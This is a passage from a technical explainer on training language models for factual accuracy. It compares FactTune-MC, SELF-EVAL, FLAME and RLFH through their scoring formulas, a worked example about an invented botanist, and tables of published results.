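5. The average over all claims is the answer's score. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ties are left out.

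The policy is first fine-tuned on all of the answers and then trained on the pairs with DPO.

As a formula, an answer $y$ with $n$ claims scores

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a} \frac{c_i(a)}{20}$$

where $c_i(a)$ is the number of times Llama-1 gave answer $a$ to the $i$th question. The claim itself doesn't appear in the formula. It determines which question Llama-1 has to answer, but nothing checks whether Llama-1's usual answer agrees with it.

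The wording of the question strongly affects the claim's score. GPT-3.5 should turn the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello into "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might name a sport, and the claim would get a low score even though the model would name the cello if asked for the instrument.

The invented botanist Elin Marsk shows how the scoring works. The first biography gives her birthplace as Tartu, when it was really Pärnu, and everything else in it is true. Suppose Llama-1 answers the six questions like this:

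| Question about Marsk | Most common answer | Times out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was her nationality? | Estonian | 20 | 1.00 |
| What was her profession? | Botanist | 18 | 0.90 |
| In which town was she born? | Tartu | 9 | 0.45 |
| In which year was she born? | 1911 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Which plants did she study? | Mosses | 14 | 0.70 |
| In which year did she publish a field guide? | 1954 | 8 | 0.40 |

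The average is 0.73. A second biography leaves out the birthplace and the field guide. Its four remaining claims average 0.89, so it is the preferred response in the pair. The policy learns to prefer a biography that has no errors but omits a true statement about the field guide.

A third biography differs from the first only in correctly giving Pärnu as the birthplace. It leads to the same six questions and also scores 0.73, so the pair is a tie and is discarded. Even a biography that put her birth in 1923 would get 0.95 for that claim, because Llama-1 would still answer 1911 nineteen times out of twenty. That mistake should be rare, since a model that nearly always answers 1911 will seldom write 1923. FactTune-MC can teach a policy to avoid topics on which Llama-1 gives inconsistent answers, but it can't directly teach the policy which of two competing answers to give.

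It also rewards mistakes that Llama-1 makes consistently. If all 20 answers were Tartu, that false birthplace would get a perfect score. Adding it to the four-claim biography would raise the average from 0.89 to 0.91, so the version with the error would beat the version without it.

Such errors are common enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on two sets of questions and collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. A measure of disagreement between samples detected errors with an AUROC of 82% to 92% when the wrong answers varied, but only 36% to 54% when they were constant, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the constant ones, so the errors that remain in a better model are harder to detect this way.

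### What FactTune-MC achieved

Tian and colleagues trained on ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and on six answers to each of 900 questions about 150 medical conditions. Ten biographies make 45 pairs and six answers make 15, so each task had about 13,000 pairs before excluding ties. They tested on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. For comparison, they also trained FactTune-FS, which works the same way except that a fact-checking model compares each claim with Wikipedia. Each cell in this table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, followed by the share that was correct.

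| Policy and task | Supervised tuning only | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 (56.8%) | 10.59 / 2.94 (78.3%) | 14.81 / 3.75 (81.2%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 (63.0%) | 12.31 / 6.88 (64.2%) | 10.88 / 4.50 (70.7%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 (70.1%) | 11.31 / 2.06 (84.6%) | 17.06 / 2.00 (89.5%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 (63.5%) | 11.41 / 4.80 (70.4%) | 12.53 / 3.47 (78.3%) |

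On Llama-2 biographies, FactTune-MC removed 60% of the incorrect claims and 7% of the correct ones, a large improvement for a method that uses no reference text. This fits the Marsk example, in which the policy mostly learns to leave out claims in which Llama-1 has low confidence. FactTune-FS had almost the same number of errors but added nearly five correct claims per biography, probably because Wikipedia can confirm true claims even when Llama-1's confidence in them is low, whereas FactTune-MC penalizes them.

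The medical results are weaker. After FactTune-MC, Llama-1's errors rose from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer. Its share of correct claims still rose slightly, because it also made more correct claims. Llama-2 improved on medical questions, but only about half as much as with the Wikipedia check.

FactTune-MC made fewer factual errors than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own RLHF version of the model. It got 15.4% of its biographical claims wrong, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-Chat, a reduction of 39%. On medical questions the error rate was 29.6%, compared with 36.4%, a reduction of 19%. The paper's headline reductions of 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions are for FactTune-FS. However, Llama-2-Chat wrote 19 correct claims per biography and FactTune-MC wrote 11, so a reader who wanted a full account of someone's life might still prefer Llama-2-Chat.

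Starting from the chat model avoided much of this loss. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-MC to Llama-2-Chat, correct claims per biography rose from 19.03 to 20.91 and errors fell from 6.41 to 4.84. The share of claims that were correct rose from 74.8% to 81.2%, close to the 83.1% that FactTune-FS reached from the same starting point. But on medical questions, this share changed by less than one percentage point and the number of errors rose slightly.

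FactTune-MC's gains on biographies are unlikely to come from exploiting the test. It trains on Llama-1's confidence, while the test compares claims with Wikipedia, so learning only to raise the confidence score would have given the policy no obvious advantage. The risk was greater for FactTune-FS, which uses FActScore for both training and testing. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check biographical claims from the Llama-1 version of FactTune-FS against Wikipedia. By this human count, the share of correct claims also rose, from 58% to 85%. The researchers did not run the same check on FactTune-MC.

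After training, both versions also wrote simpler, more direct sentences and sometimes put true facts about a person in an odd order. GPT-4 rated the Llama-1 version of FactTune-FS as less conversational than the supervised model in 31 of 40 cases. The 2024 FLAME paper later argued that tuning for factuality alone also makes a model worse at following instructions.

### SELF-EVAL: asking whether the claim is true

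Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, objected that repeated sampling still measures what a model tends to write, which may not reflect what it knows, so they used P(True) instead. As in FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and turns them into questions. SELF-EVAL then prompts the model with each question and its claim, labeled a "proposed answer", to judge whether the claim is true or false. The answer's score is the average P(True) over all its claims. The highest-scoring answers to each prompt become the preferred ones, and the method pairs each of them with the rest.

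Because this score is computed for the claim itself, it can differ between two answers to the same question. If the model gave a P(True) of 35% to the claim that Marsk was born in Tartu and 60% to the claim that she was born in Pärnu, the biography with Pärnu would score about 0.04 higher than an otherwise identical one with Tartu, and would be preferred. FactTune-MC would score the two equally. Tan and colleagues also found that constant errors affect P(True) less. Its AUROC fell from 67–85% on varying errors to 53–75% on constant ones, which is poor but usually better than chance.

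The untuned model was a weak judge, however. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions by checking whether it gave the correct option a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one. It could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC was 51%, or on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, where it was 53%. The AUROC was 80% on everyday common-sense questions, but the model was clearly overconfident about them.

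To improve the judge, the researchers used a method they call self-knowledge tuning, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on questions with known answers. They took about 50,000 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The model answered each question several times, and a separate model compared each answer with the known one and marked it correct if the two meant the same. The researchers then trained the judge to label each answer "True" or "False" to match these marks. They kept repeated answers in the data, so the judge trained most on the answers the model gives most often.

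If $r_+$ is the right verdict and $r_-$ the wrong one, the loss for one exercise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\phi(r_+) - \log \pi_\phi(r_-)\big) = -\log \frac{\pi_\phi(r_+)}{\pi_\phi(r_+) + \pi_\phi(r_-)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the judge's probability for a verdict, given the question and the answer. The first form looks like DPO without a reference model, but it simplifies to the usual penalty for a two-way prediction. If the judge gives "True" 80% and "False" 20% for a false answer, the loss is 1.61. At 30% and 70% it is 0.36. This kind of loss rewards honest probabilities, so it should improve calibration as well as accuracy.

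Tuning raised the AUROC on all five tests by 4 to 8 percentage points. It reached 59% on TruthfulQA and 60% on MedQA, so on these two the tuned judge would still rank a wrong option above the right one about 40% of the time. The options came from existing tests, and claims the model generates itself may be harder to judge, as Kadavath and colleagues found.

It was also uncertain how well such tuning would generalize to new kinds of questions. In a related experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 86% on other trivia questions but 61% on story completion. Adding story completions and other tasks to the training raised the story-completion figure to 85%. Zhang and colleagues' mixture of Wikipedia and many other tasks was therefore a sensible choice for a judge of biographies.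 It also means that the judge was trained on Wikipedia, which FActScore later used to score the policy.

With the tuned judge, the policy's FActScore on biographies rose from 30.72% to 38.28% for LLaMA-7B (Llama-1) and from 40.54% to 46.50% for Llama-2-7B. LLaMA-7B made about three fewer errors per biography and slightly more correct claims. Llama-2-7B wrote longer biographies, and its correct claims per biography rose from 8.84 to 12.12 while its incorrect ones rose from 12.65 to 14.44. FactTune-MC had likewise increased Llama-1's errors on medical questions. Averaging over claims doesn't prevent this, since a longer answer can contain more errors and still have a higher average.

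When Llama-2 trained on the untuned judge's scores, the share of its written TruthfulQA answers that were truthful fell from 50% to 45%, though more of the answers were informative. With the tuned judge, the truthful share rose to 55%. LLaMA-7B improved with either judge, but more with the tuned one.

### Why FactTune-MC barely worked the second time

Zhang and colleagues also trained FactTune-MC as a baseline. It raised FActScore from 30.72% to 30.92% on LLaMA-7B and from 40.54% to 42.71% on Llama-2-7B. Tian and colleagues had reported much larger gains, of 21 and 14 points, on biographies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because they used considerably fewer training prompts.

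Too few prompts could weaken the training, but that doesn't fully explain the result. A model trained on too little data should stay close to where it began, but after training in the replication, LLaMA-7B wrote 31% more claims per biography, with more correct and more incorrect ones. In the original experiment, FactTune-MC had roughly halved the number of claims Llama-1 made. The baselines also differed, since Tian and colleagues compared against models they had already fine-tuned on the task, while Zhang and colleagues compared against base models with only a few examples in the prompt. The two sets of results don't show how much FactTune-MC helps in general, but they suggest that its effect depends heavily on the setup.

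The replication is more useful for comparing ways of measuring confidence, since Zhang and colleagues trained all of the policies in one study. SELF-EVAL with the tuned judge clearly beat FactTune-MC, but that judge had learned from tens of thousands of known answers, which FactTune-MC did not use. With the untuned judge, SELF-EVAL's FActScore on biographies was 42.73% for Llama-2, against 42.71% for FactTune-MC, and 31.33% against 30.92% for LLaMA-7B. Asking the model about a claim was therefore hardly better than counting repeated answers until the judge had been taught with correct answers, although in theory it should be better because it can distinguish Pärnu from Tartu.

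### How much of the checking was the model's own

| Task | FactTune-MC | SELF-EVAL with the tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidate answers | Llama-1-7B | The model being trained |
| Extracting claims and writing questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Supplying the confidence | Llama-1-7B, from 20 answers | A tuned copy of the model, from its verdict on the claim |
| Teaching the judge | None | About 82,000 prompts with known answers |

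Tian and colleagues also tried a simpler version that resampled the names and other entities in each biography instead of having GPT-3.5 prepare claims and questions. With 12 samples per item, 69% of the claims in the resulting policy's biographies were correct, compared with 84% when GPT-3.5 prepared the claims and questions. The two versions did equally well on medical questions. Biographies were more accurate when the simple word-matching program grouped the answers than when GPT-3.5 did.

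In the Llama-2 experiments, FactTune-MC took its confidence scores from Llama-1, so the model was not really checking itself. This may have been an advantage. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same false answer every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. A second model can therefore expose errors that the first model's own confidence would not reveal. But Llama-1 and Llama-2 are more closely related than those two models, and Tian and colleagues did not test whether Llama-2's own confidence would have worked better or worse.

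SELF-EVAL used the policy's own knowledge, but its best results also depended on tuning the judge with known answers. The untuned version comes closest to a model that improves by checking itself, although GPT-3.5 still extracted the claims. This version raised FActScore by 0.6 points on LLaMA-7B and 2.2 points on Llama-2-7B.

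## FLAME: training on the model's own answers, with retrieval to check facts

FactTune-MC and SELF-EVAL trained models for accuracy alone. A general assistant also has to tell stories, solve equations and follow instructions, and training for those tasks can undo gains in accuracy. FLAME, a method that Meta researchers and university colleagues published in 2024, trains a model for accuracy and these other tasks together. The model writes some of its own training answers and grades answers for helpfulness, while a separate system that consults Wikipedia grades them for accuracy.

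### A model that grades its own helpfulness

FLAME starts from self-rewarding, a method that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In ordinary RLHF, developers train the reward model once and freeze it. Yuan and colleagues instead used the policy itself as the judge, hoping it would get better at judging as it got better at answering.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round of training then had four steps:

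1. A separate chat model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each answer out of 5, three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on all the pairs.

Over two rounds, the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 rated the policy's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The policy also became a slightly better judge. Its choice of the better of two answers matched people's choice 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

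Under the grading prompt, answers earn points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not for correctness. The prompt also mentions using web search knowledge, although the model could not search. These instructions give the judge little reason to mark down a well-organized biography for a wrong birthplace. The policy's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues did not investigate whether the policy had begun to exploit its own grades.

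### More accurate training answers, a less accurate model

Before designing the full method in *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study on biographies with the smaller Llama-2 7B. To get training answers more accurate than the model's own, they gave the base model ten Wikipedia passages with each request, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these biographies and tested it, without the passages, on biographies of 183 other people.

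| Training | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on retrieval-written biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-written biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

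The best result came from a procedure that was essentially FactTune-FS, which ranks the model's own biographies by checking them against Wikipedia. The gain was much smaller than Tian and colleagues had reported, possibly because Lin and colleagues deliberately included obscure people. The worst result came from training on pairs in which the preferred biographies were, on average, far more accurate than the rejected ones.

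Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieval-written biographies that the model doesn't know. Suppose the model reads an encyclopedia entry on the fictional botanist Elin Marsk and writes that she was born in Pärnu. A developer then removes the entry and trains the model to give the same answer. If the model has never learned where Marsk was born, it can memorize this one fact, but it can also learn a habit of giving a precise birthplace for any botanist. A model with this habit invents a town when a user asks about a different botanist.

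The claim counts fit this explanation. Compared with fine-tuning on the same kind of biographies, DPO with retrieval-written answers taught the model to write more, about 48 claims per biography instead of 37. The number of incorrect claims rose by eleven, while the number of correct claims fell by less than one.

The drop may also have occurred because DPO can't effectively teach a preferred answer that the starting model would almost never write, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) shows. That paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model on such answers first. Lin and colleagues appear to have done this, since they compare the 23.5% with the score of the model fine-tuned on retrieval-written biographies. This limitation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

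### Do unfamiliar facts cause the errors?

Later experiments confirm that training on unfamiliar facts makes models less accurate, but they disagree about why. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a small model about some of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people. When they replaced all the fine-tuning examples of one kind of fact, such as universities, with facts about people the model had never seen, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. It also got worse at questions about real people and places.

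The harm depended less on the number of new facts than on whether any familiar facts of the same kind remained. When some did, accuracy fell slowly until new facts dominated. When Dang and colleagues removed the familiar facts, even a few new ones did serious damage. The model also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training largely repaired this. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages what a model knew about others, while the new facts take longer to learn. Mixing old facts back in helped only partly.

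Kaplan and colleagues found that the harm done by unfamiliar facts depended on whether they were attached to realistic names or random codes, with partly random names causing intermediate losses. This points to interference between similar facts, because the name should make no difference if a learned habit of guessing were the only cause. But they counted only errors on facts the model had known before, and a habit of guessing would do most of its damage on facts the model had never known. The biographies in the pilot study were full of such unknown facts, so both explanations may be right.

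Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested FLAME's premise most directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They split human-written training answers into claims, asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, and classified the claim as known if the model could recall it consistently. They then built three training sets in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same.

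| Known claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Total supported claims | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on known claims clearly made the biographies more reliable, but much of the effect was that the model refused to answer more often. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, yet only the one whose other examples were limited to claims it already knew refused often. That model would give users fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones.

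Having the model write its own training answers is an easier way to keep them familiar to it, but a less dependable one. When Becker and colleagues applied FLAME's fine-tuning step to a model with 4 billion parameters, 34.0% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after training on human-written answers. Fine-tuning on a base model's answers can also reinforce the claims it made up.

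*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) helps to separate the benefit of training on familiar text from the benefit of checking that text. The experiments compared training on reference documents with training on a model's own text, cut to the same number of claims. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on biographies, accuracy was 32.9% after training on the documents, 42.2% after training on randomly chosen claims from its own text, and 60.5% after training on only those claims that the documents supported. Across three models and three subjects, training on the model's own unchecked text gave higher accuracy than training on the documents in six of nine cases, and training on its checked text did so in all nine. Filtering claims with a probe of the model's internal activations often worked better still. But every version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on biographies wrote far shorter ones than the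 original model, with at most 16 claims instead of 78.

### The full method

FLAME trains a model on its own text and adds a factual check, but does both only for prompts that call for facts. Lin and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 70B, first in supervised fine-tuning and then in DPO.

For fine-tuning, FLAME uses the same 3,200 Open Assistant prompts as Yuan and colleagues. A version of the model already fine-tuned on the human answers classifies each prompt by whether it needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A brief history of coffee needs such knowledge, for example, while a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. This model classifies 1,013 prompts as factual. For each of these, the base model writes ten answers, given five similar prompts with their human answers as examples. The other 2,187 prompts keep their human answers. Nothing checks the model's answers for errors at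 this stage.

For DPO, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts and grades their helpfulness, as in self-rewarding. The best and worst answers form a helpfulness pair. If the prompt needs facts, a separate scorer also grades the same four answers:

1. A fine-tuned Llama-2 7B splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. A search system finds ten relevant Wikipedia passages.
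3. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model reads the passages and judges each claim true or false.
4. The share of true claims becomes the answer's factuality score.

The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a factuality pair. The scorer is not very accurate. When Lin and colleagues used it to rank answers by number of errors, the correlation with human annotations was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the 70B model in step 3, the correlation was 0.31, so the policy could have checked its own claims almost as well if it had the retrieved passages.

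The researchers did not add the two grades together. They kept 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs as separate sets and sampled uniformly between them during training. If this means that each set had an equal chance of being drawn, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{help}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{fact}})$$

where $D_{\text{help}}$ and $D_{\text{fact}}$ are the two sets of pairs. Training used 500 batches of 64 pairs, so the model would have seen each factuality pair about four times and most helpfulness pairs once at most.

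The two sets of pairs can favor different answers. Suppose the model writes a long biography of Marsk with the wrong birthplace and a shorter one with no errors, and grades them 4.3 and 4.0 for helpfulness. The long biography can then be preferred in a helpfulness pair and the short one in a factuality pair. Lin and colleagues discarded a factuality pair if its helpfulness grades differed by more than 0.5, so they would keep this one. If the model had graded the short biography 3.5, they would have kept only the helpfulness pair, which favors the biography with the error.

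FLAME also tried a single combined grade, which gave many more pairs. This barely changed FActScore and slightly lowered the win rate on instruction following.

### What FLAME achieved

The win rates in this table come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers to 805 varied instructions. The table compares each model with the self-rewarding baseline, so a win rate of 50% means the model did as well as the baseline.

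| Fine-tuning answers | DPO pairs | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human | Helpfulness (baseline) | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Human | Factuality | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Human | Both | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| FLAME | None | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
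| FLAME | Both (full method) | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

The full method raised FActScore from 42.3% to 47.9%. Errors per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, while correct claims rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9, so the model did not become more accurate just by writing less. With a 51.2% win rate, the model followed instructions about as well as the baseline.

Training the model on its own helpfulness grades made its biographies less accurate. FActScore fell from 44.7% to 42.3%, with 3.5 more correct claims and 8.2 more errors per biography. On factual prompts taken from AlpacaEval, however, the same training raised FActScore from 38.6% to 41.6%.

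Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found the same problem with preference data from people and other models. Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models they tested. Their remedy is simpler than FLAME's. If a preferred answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, they swap the two, and they give extra weight to pairs that differ in accuracy. This method cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42% to 8%. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the trained models may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini labels as true, rather than what is true.

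On biographies, most of FLAME's gain came from changing the fine-tuning answers, which raised the final FActScore from 42.3% to 46.3%. The factuality pairs added another 1.6 points. On the AlpacaEval factual prompts, the factuality pairs accounted for most of the gain, 4.8 of 7.1 points. Even so, the DPO stage as a whole made biographies less accurate, raising errors from 19.5 after FLAME's fine-tuning to 28.5, because the factuality pairs offset only part of the accuracy lost by training for helpfulness.

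Letting the model choose which prompts needed facts worked well. Applying the factuality pairs to every prompt instead reduced the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%, though it made biographies slightly more accurate.

Lin and colleagues also tried having the model pick out the factual sentences in each answer and scoring only those, since an opening such as "Of course" contains nothing to verify. This made the results worse. FActScore fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, and errors rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per biography. They think the model often chose the wrong sentences. If it classifies a false sentence as having nothing to verify, that sentence is never checked, and the answer containing it can then win a factuality pair.

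### Repeating the experiment

Meta did not release FLAME's code. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt the method at the 70B scale and confirmed the gain in accuracy, with a biography FActScore of 54.2%. They could not confirm that FLAME achieves this without reducing helpfulness, since their version won only 37.7% of comparisons with the baseline, against the published 51.2%. They had to use a different judge and replace Meta's unreleased reward models with public ones, which may partly explain the lower win rate.

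Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME and four other methods, and tested them all the same way. FLAME brought no significant improvement. In biographies, a web search supported 33.8% of claims, compared with 35.1% for the original model, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6. The model had already been through Meta's instruction training, which leaves less for FLAME to correct. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, and did so only once for each method.

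The factuality score may also be unreliable. In a test that used each method's reward to score the answers of all the models, FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model above the one trained with FLAME. The share of supported claims also doesn't measure relevance, so a true but off-topic sentence raises an answer's score as much as a useful one. Retrieval adds work, because the scorer has to search for evidence and check every claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the search by rewarding a model for stating what its base version had already learned.

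## RLFH and Kimi K2: the model as judge while it is being trained

FLAME collects a batch of answers, grades them, and then trains on the grades. RLFH ("Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination"), a method from 2024, and Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, judge answers during training instead. At every step, the policy writes new answers, a judge scores them, and training updates the policy with those scores before it writes again.

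Scoring fresh answers matters because a policy's errors change as it learns. Suppose a model learns to stop inventing birthplaces but starts inventing prizes. Preference pairs collected at the start of training would contain few false prizes, so they would do little to correct the new error. A judge that scores the model's current answers can penalize false prizes as soon as they appear.

When the policy is its own judge, training changes the judge too. It may become better at judging, as happened to a small extent with self-rewarding language models, or it may become more lenient. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge prevents both changes.

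### How RLFH judges an answer

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, gave the policy every judging task in RLFH:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. It splits the answer into sentences and lists the atomic claims in each. Sentences without a factual claim drop out.
3. A search finds passages relevant to each claim in a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023.
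4. The policy reads the passages and labels the claim correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter.
5. The policy rates the claim's informativeness from 1 (useless or irrelevant) to 5 (answers the question), with the question and the whole answer in view.
6. Fixed formulas turn the labels into rewards, and a program attaches each reward to the place in the answer that earned it. Proximal policy optimization then updates the policy.

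Step 4 tests reading comprehension. The policy can reject the claim that Elin Marsk was born in Tartu without knowing where she was born, because the passage gives her birthplace as Pärnu. In the example in the published verification prompt, the last item of reference material is the correct answer to the user's question, so the researchers may have supplied answers to the training questions in addition to encyclopedia passages.

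The same prompt offers only three labels: correct, vague and wrong. Its example marks a hedged claim, that a magazine was "likely" started first, as correct. It is therefore unclear how the judge assigned the two hedged labels.

### From labels to rewards

Each claim earns a reward for truthfulness, and each sentence earns one for informativeness:

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(t)\,|g(u)| \qquad\qquad r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon, \textstyle\sum_i g(u_i)\big)\Big)$$

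Here $t$ is a claim's truth label, $u$ is its informativeness rating, and the sum runs over the claims in a sentence. The researchers chose the values of $f$ and $g$ by hand. For Llama-3.1-8B, $f$ is 0.2 for a correct claim, 0.1 for a hedged correct one, −1.8 for a vague one, −2.0 for a hedged wrong one and −2.2 for a wrong one. For ratings from 5 down to 1, $g$ is 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.1. The constants are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1.2$, $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = -0.9$. Without the absolute value in the first formula, a false and useless claim would earn a small bonus, because two negatives would make a positive.

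Suppose the question is "Where was the botanist Elin Marsk born?" and the policy writes: "Elin Marsk was born in Tartu. She studied mosses and published a field guide in 1954." The judge finds one claim in the first sentence and two in the second. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Place in the answer | Judgement | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tartu" | Wrong, informativeness 5 | −2.2 × 1.2 | −2.64 |
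| End of first sentence | One claim, rated 5 | 1.2 × log(1 + 1.2) | 0.95 |
| "mosses" | Correct, informativeness 3 | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| "1954" | Correct, informativeness 2 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| End of second sentence | Two claims, rated 3 and 2 | 1.2 × log(1 + 0.8 + 0.6) | 1.05 |
| Total | | | −0.36 |

The program finds these places by looking for the longest sequence of characters that a claim shares with its sentence, because the two may be worded differently. For example, the judge might list "Elin Marsk studied mosses" where the answer has "She studied mosses". The reward goes to the token, or piece of a word, where the claim ends.

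If the answer named Pärnu instead of Tartu, it would earn 2.52. If it left out the first sentence, it would earn 1.33, even though it would no longer address the question. The policy therefore earns the most by naming the right town, less by leaving the town out, and the least by naming the wrong one.

The values also determine how sure the policy should be before it names a town. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge labels the birthplace correct, and suppose it otherwise labels it wrong. The average reward for the first sentence is then $0.24a - 2.64(1-a) + 0.95$, which is positive when $a$ is above about 59%. With the values for the other model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is 43%. Without the informativeness reward, Llama's threshold would be 92%, and the policy could score well by refusing most questions. Wen and colleagues added the informativeness reward to prevent this.

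But $a$ is the chance that the judge approves a claim, which is close to the chance that the claim is true only if the judge is accurate. If the judge's false-positive rate on some kind of claim were above 59%, inventing such claims would raise the expected reward even if all of them were false. When the policy judges itself, this rate can rise during training while the formulas stay the same.

When Wikipedia doesn't cover a true claim, RLFH penalizes it almost as much as a false one. If the passages did not mention Marsk's birthplace, the judge should label even a correct answer vague, which carries a penalty of 2.16, compared with 2.64 for a false answer. RLFH thus teaches the policy to prefer facts that Wikipedia contains.

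Hedging makes little difference to the reward. Writing "probably in Tartu" would reduce the penalty for a wrong birthplace by 0.24, to 2.40, but hedging a correct one would reduce the reward by 0.12. Hedging is the best choice only when the chance of being right is between about 58% and 67%. The policy should omit the birthplace below that range and state it flatly above it.

The logarithm makes each additional claim in a sentence worth less. A detail rated 3 is worth 0.71 in its own sentence but only 0.37 when added to the sentence about the birthplace. The policy should therefore add the detail to that sentence only if its confidence in the detail is at least 72%, while 55% is enough for a separate sentence. This discourages long lists of doubtful facts, but it also slightly favors splitting an answer into short sentences.

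### What RLFH achieved

Wen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions often require combining facts from two articles. They tested the models on 256 other HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from the reading comprehension set SQuADv2, and the FActScore biographies. The policy had no reference passages during the tests. In this table, each arrow runs from the original model's result to the result after RLFH training. The share of correct claims is an average over answers, so it can't be calculated from the claim counts.

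| Model and test | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 65.2% → 71.4% | 99% → 100% |
| Llama, SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 77.7% → 78.6% | 98% → 100% |
| Llama, biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 48.7% → 55.8% | 84% → 79% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 63.4% → 65.1% | 93% → 90% |
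| Qwen, SQuADv2 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 81.3% → 83.0% | 97% → 96% |
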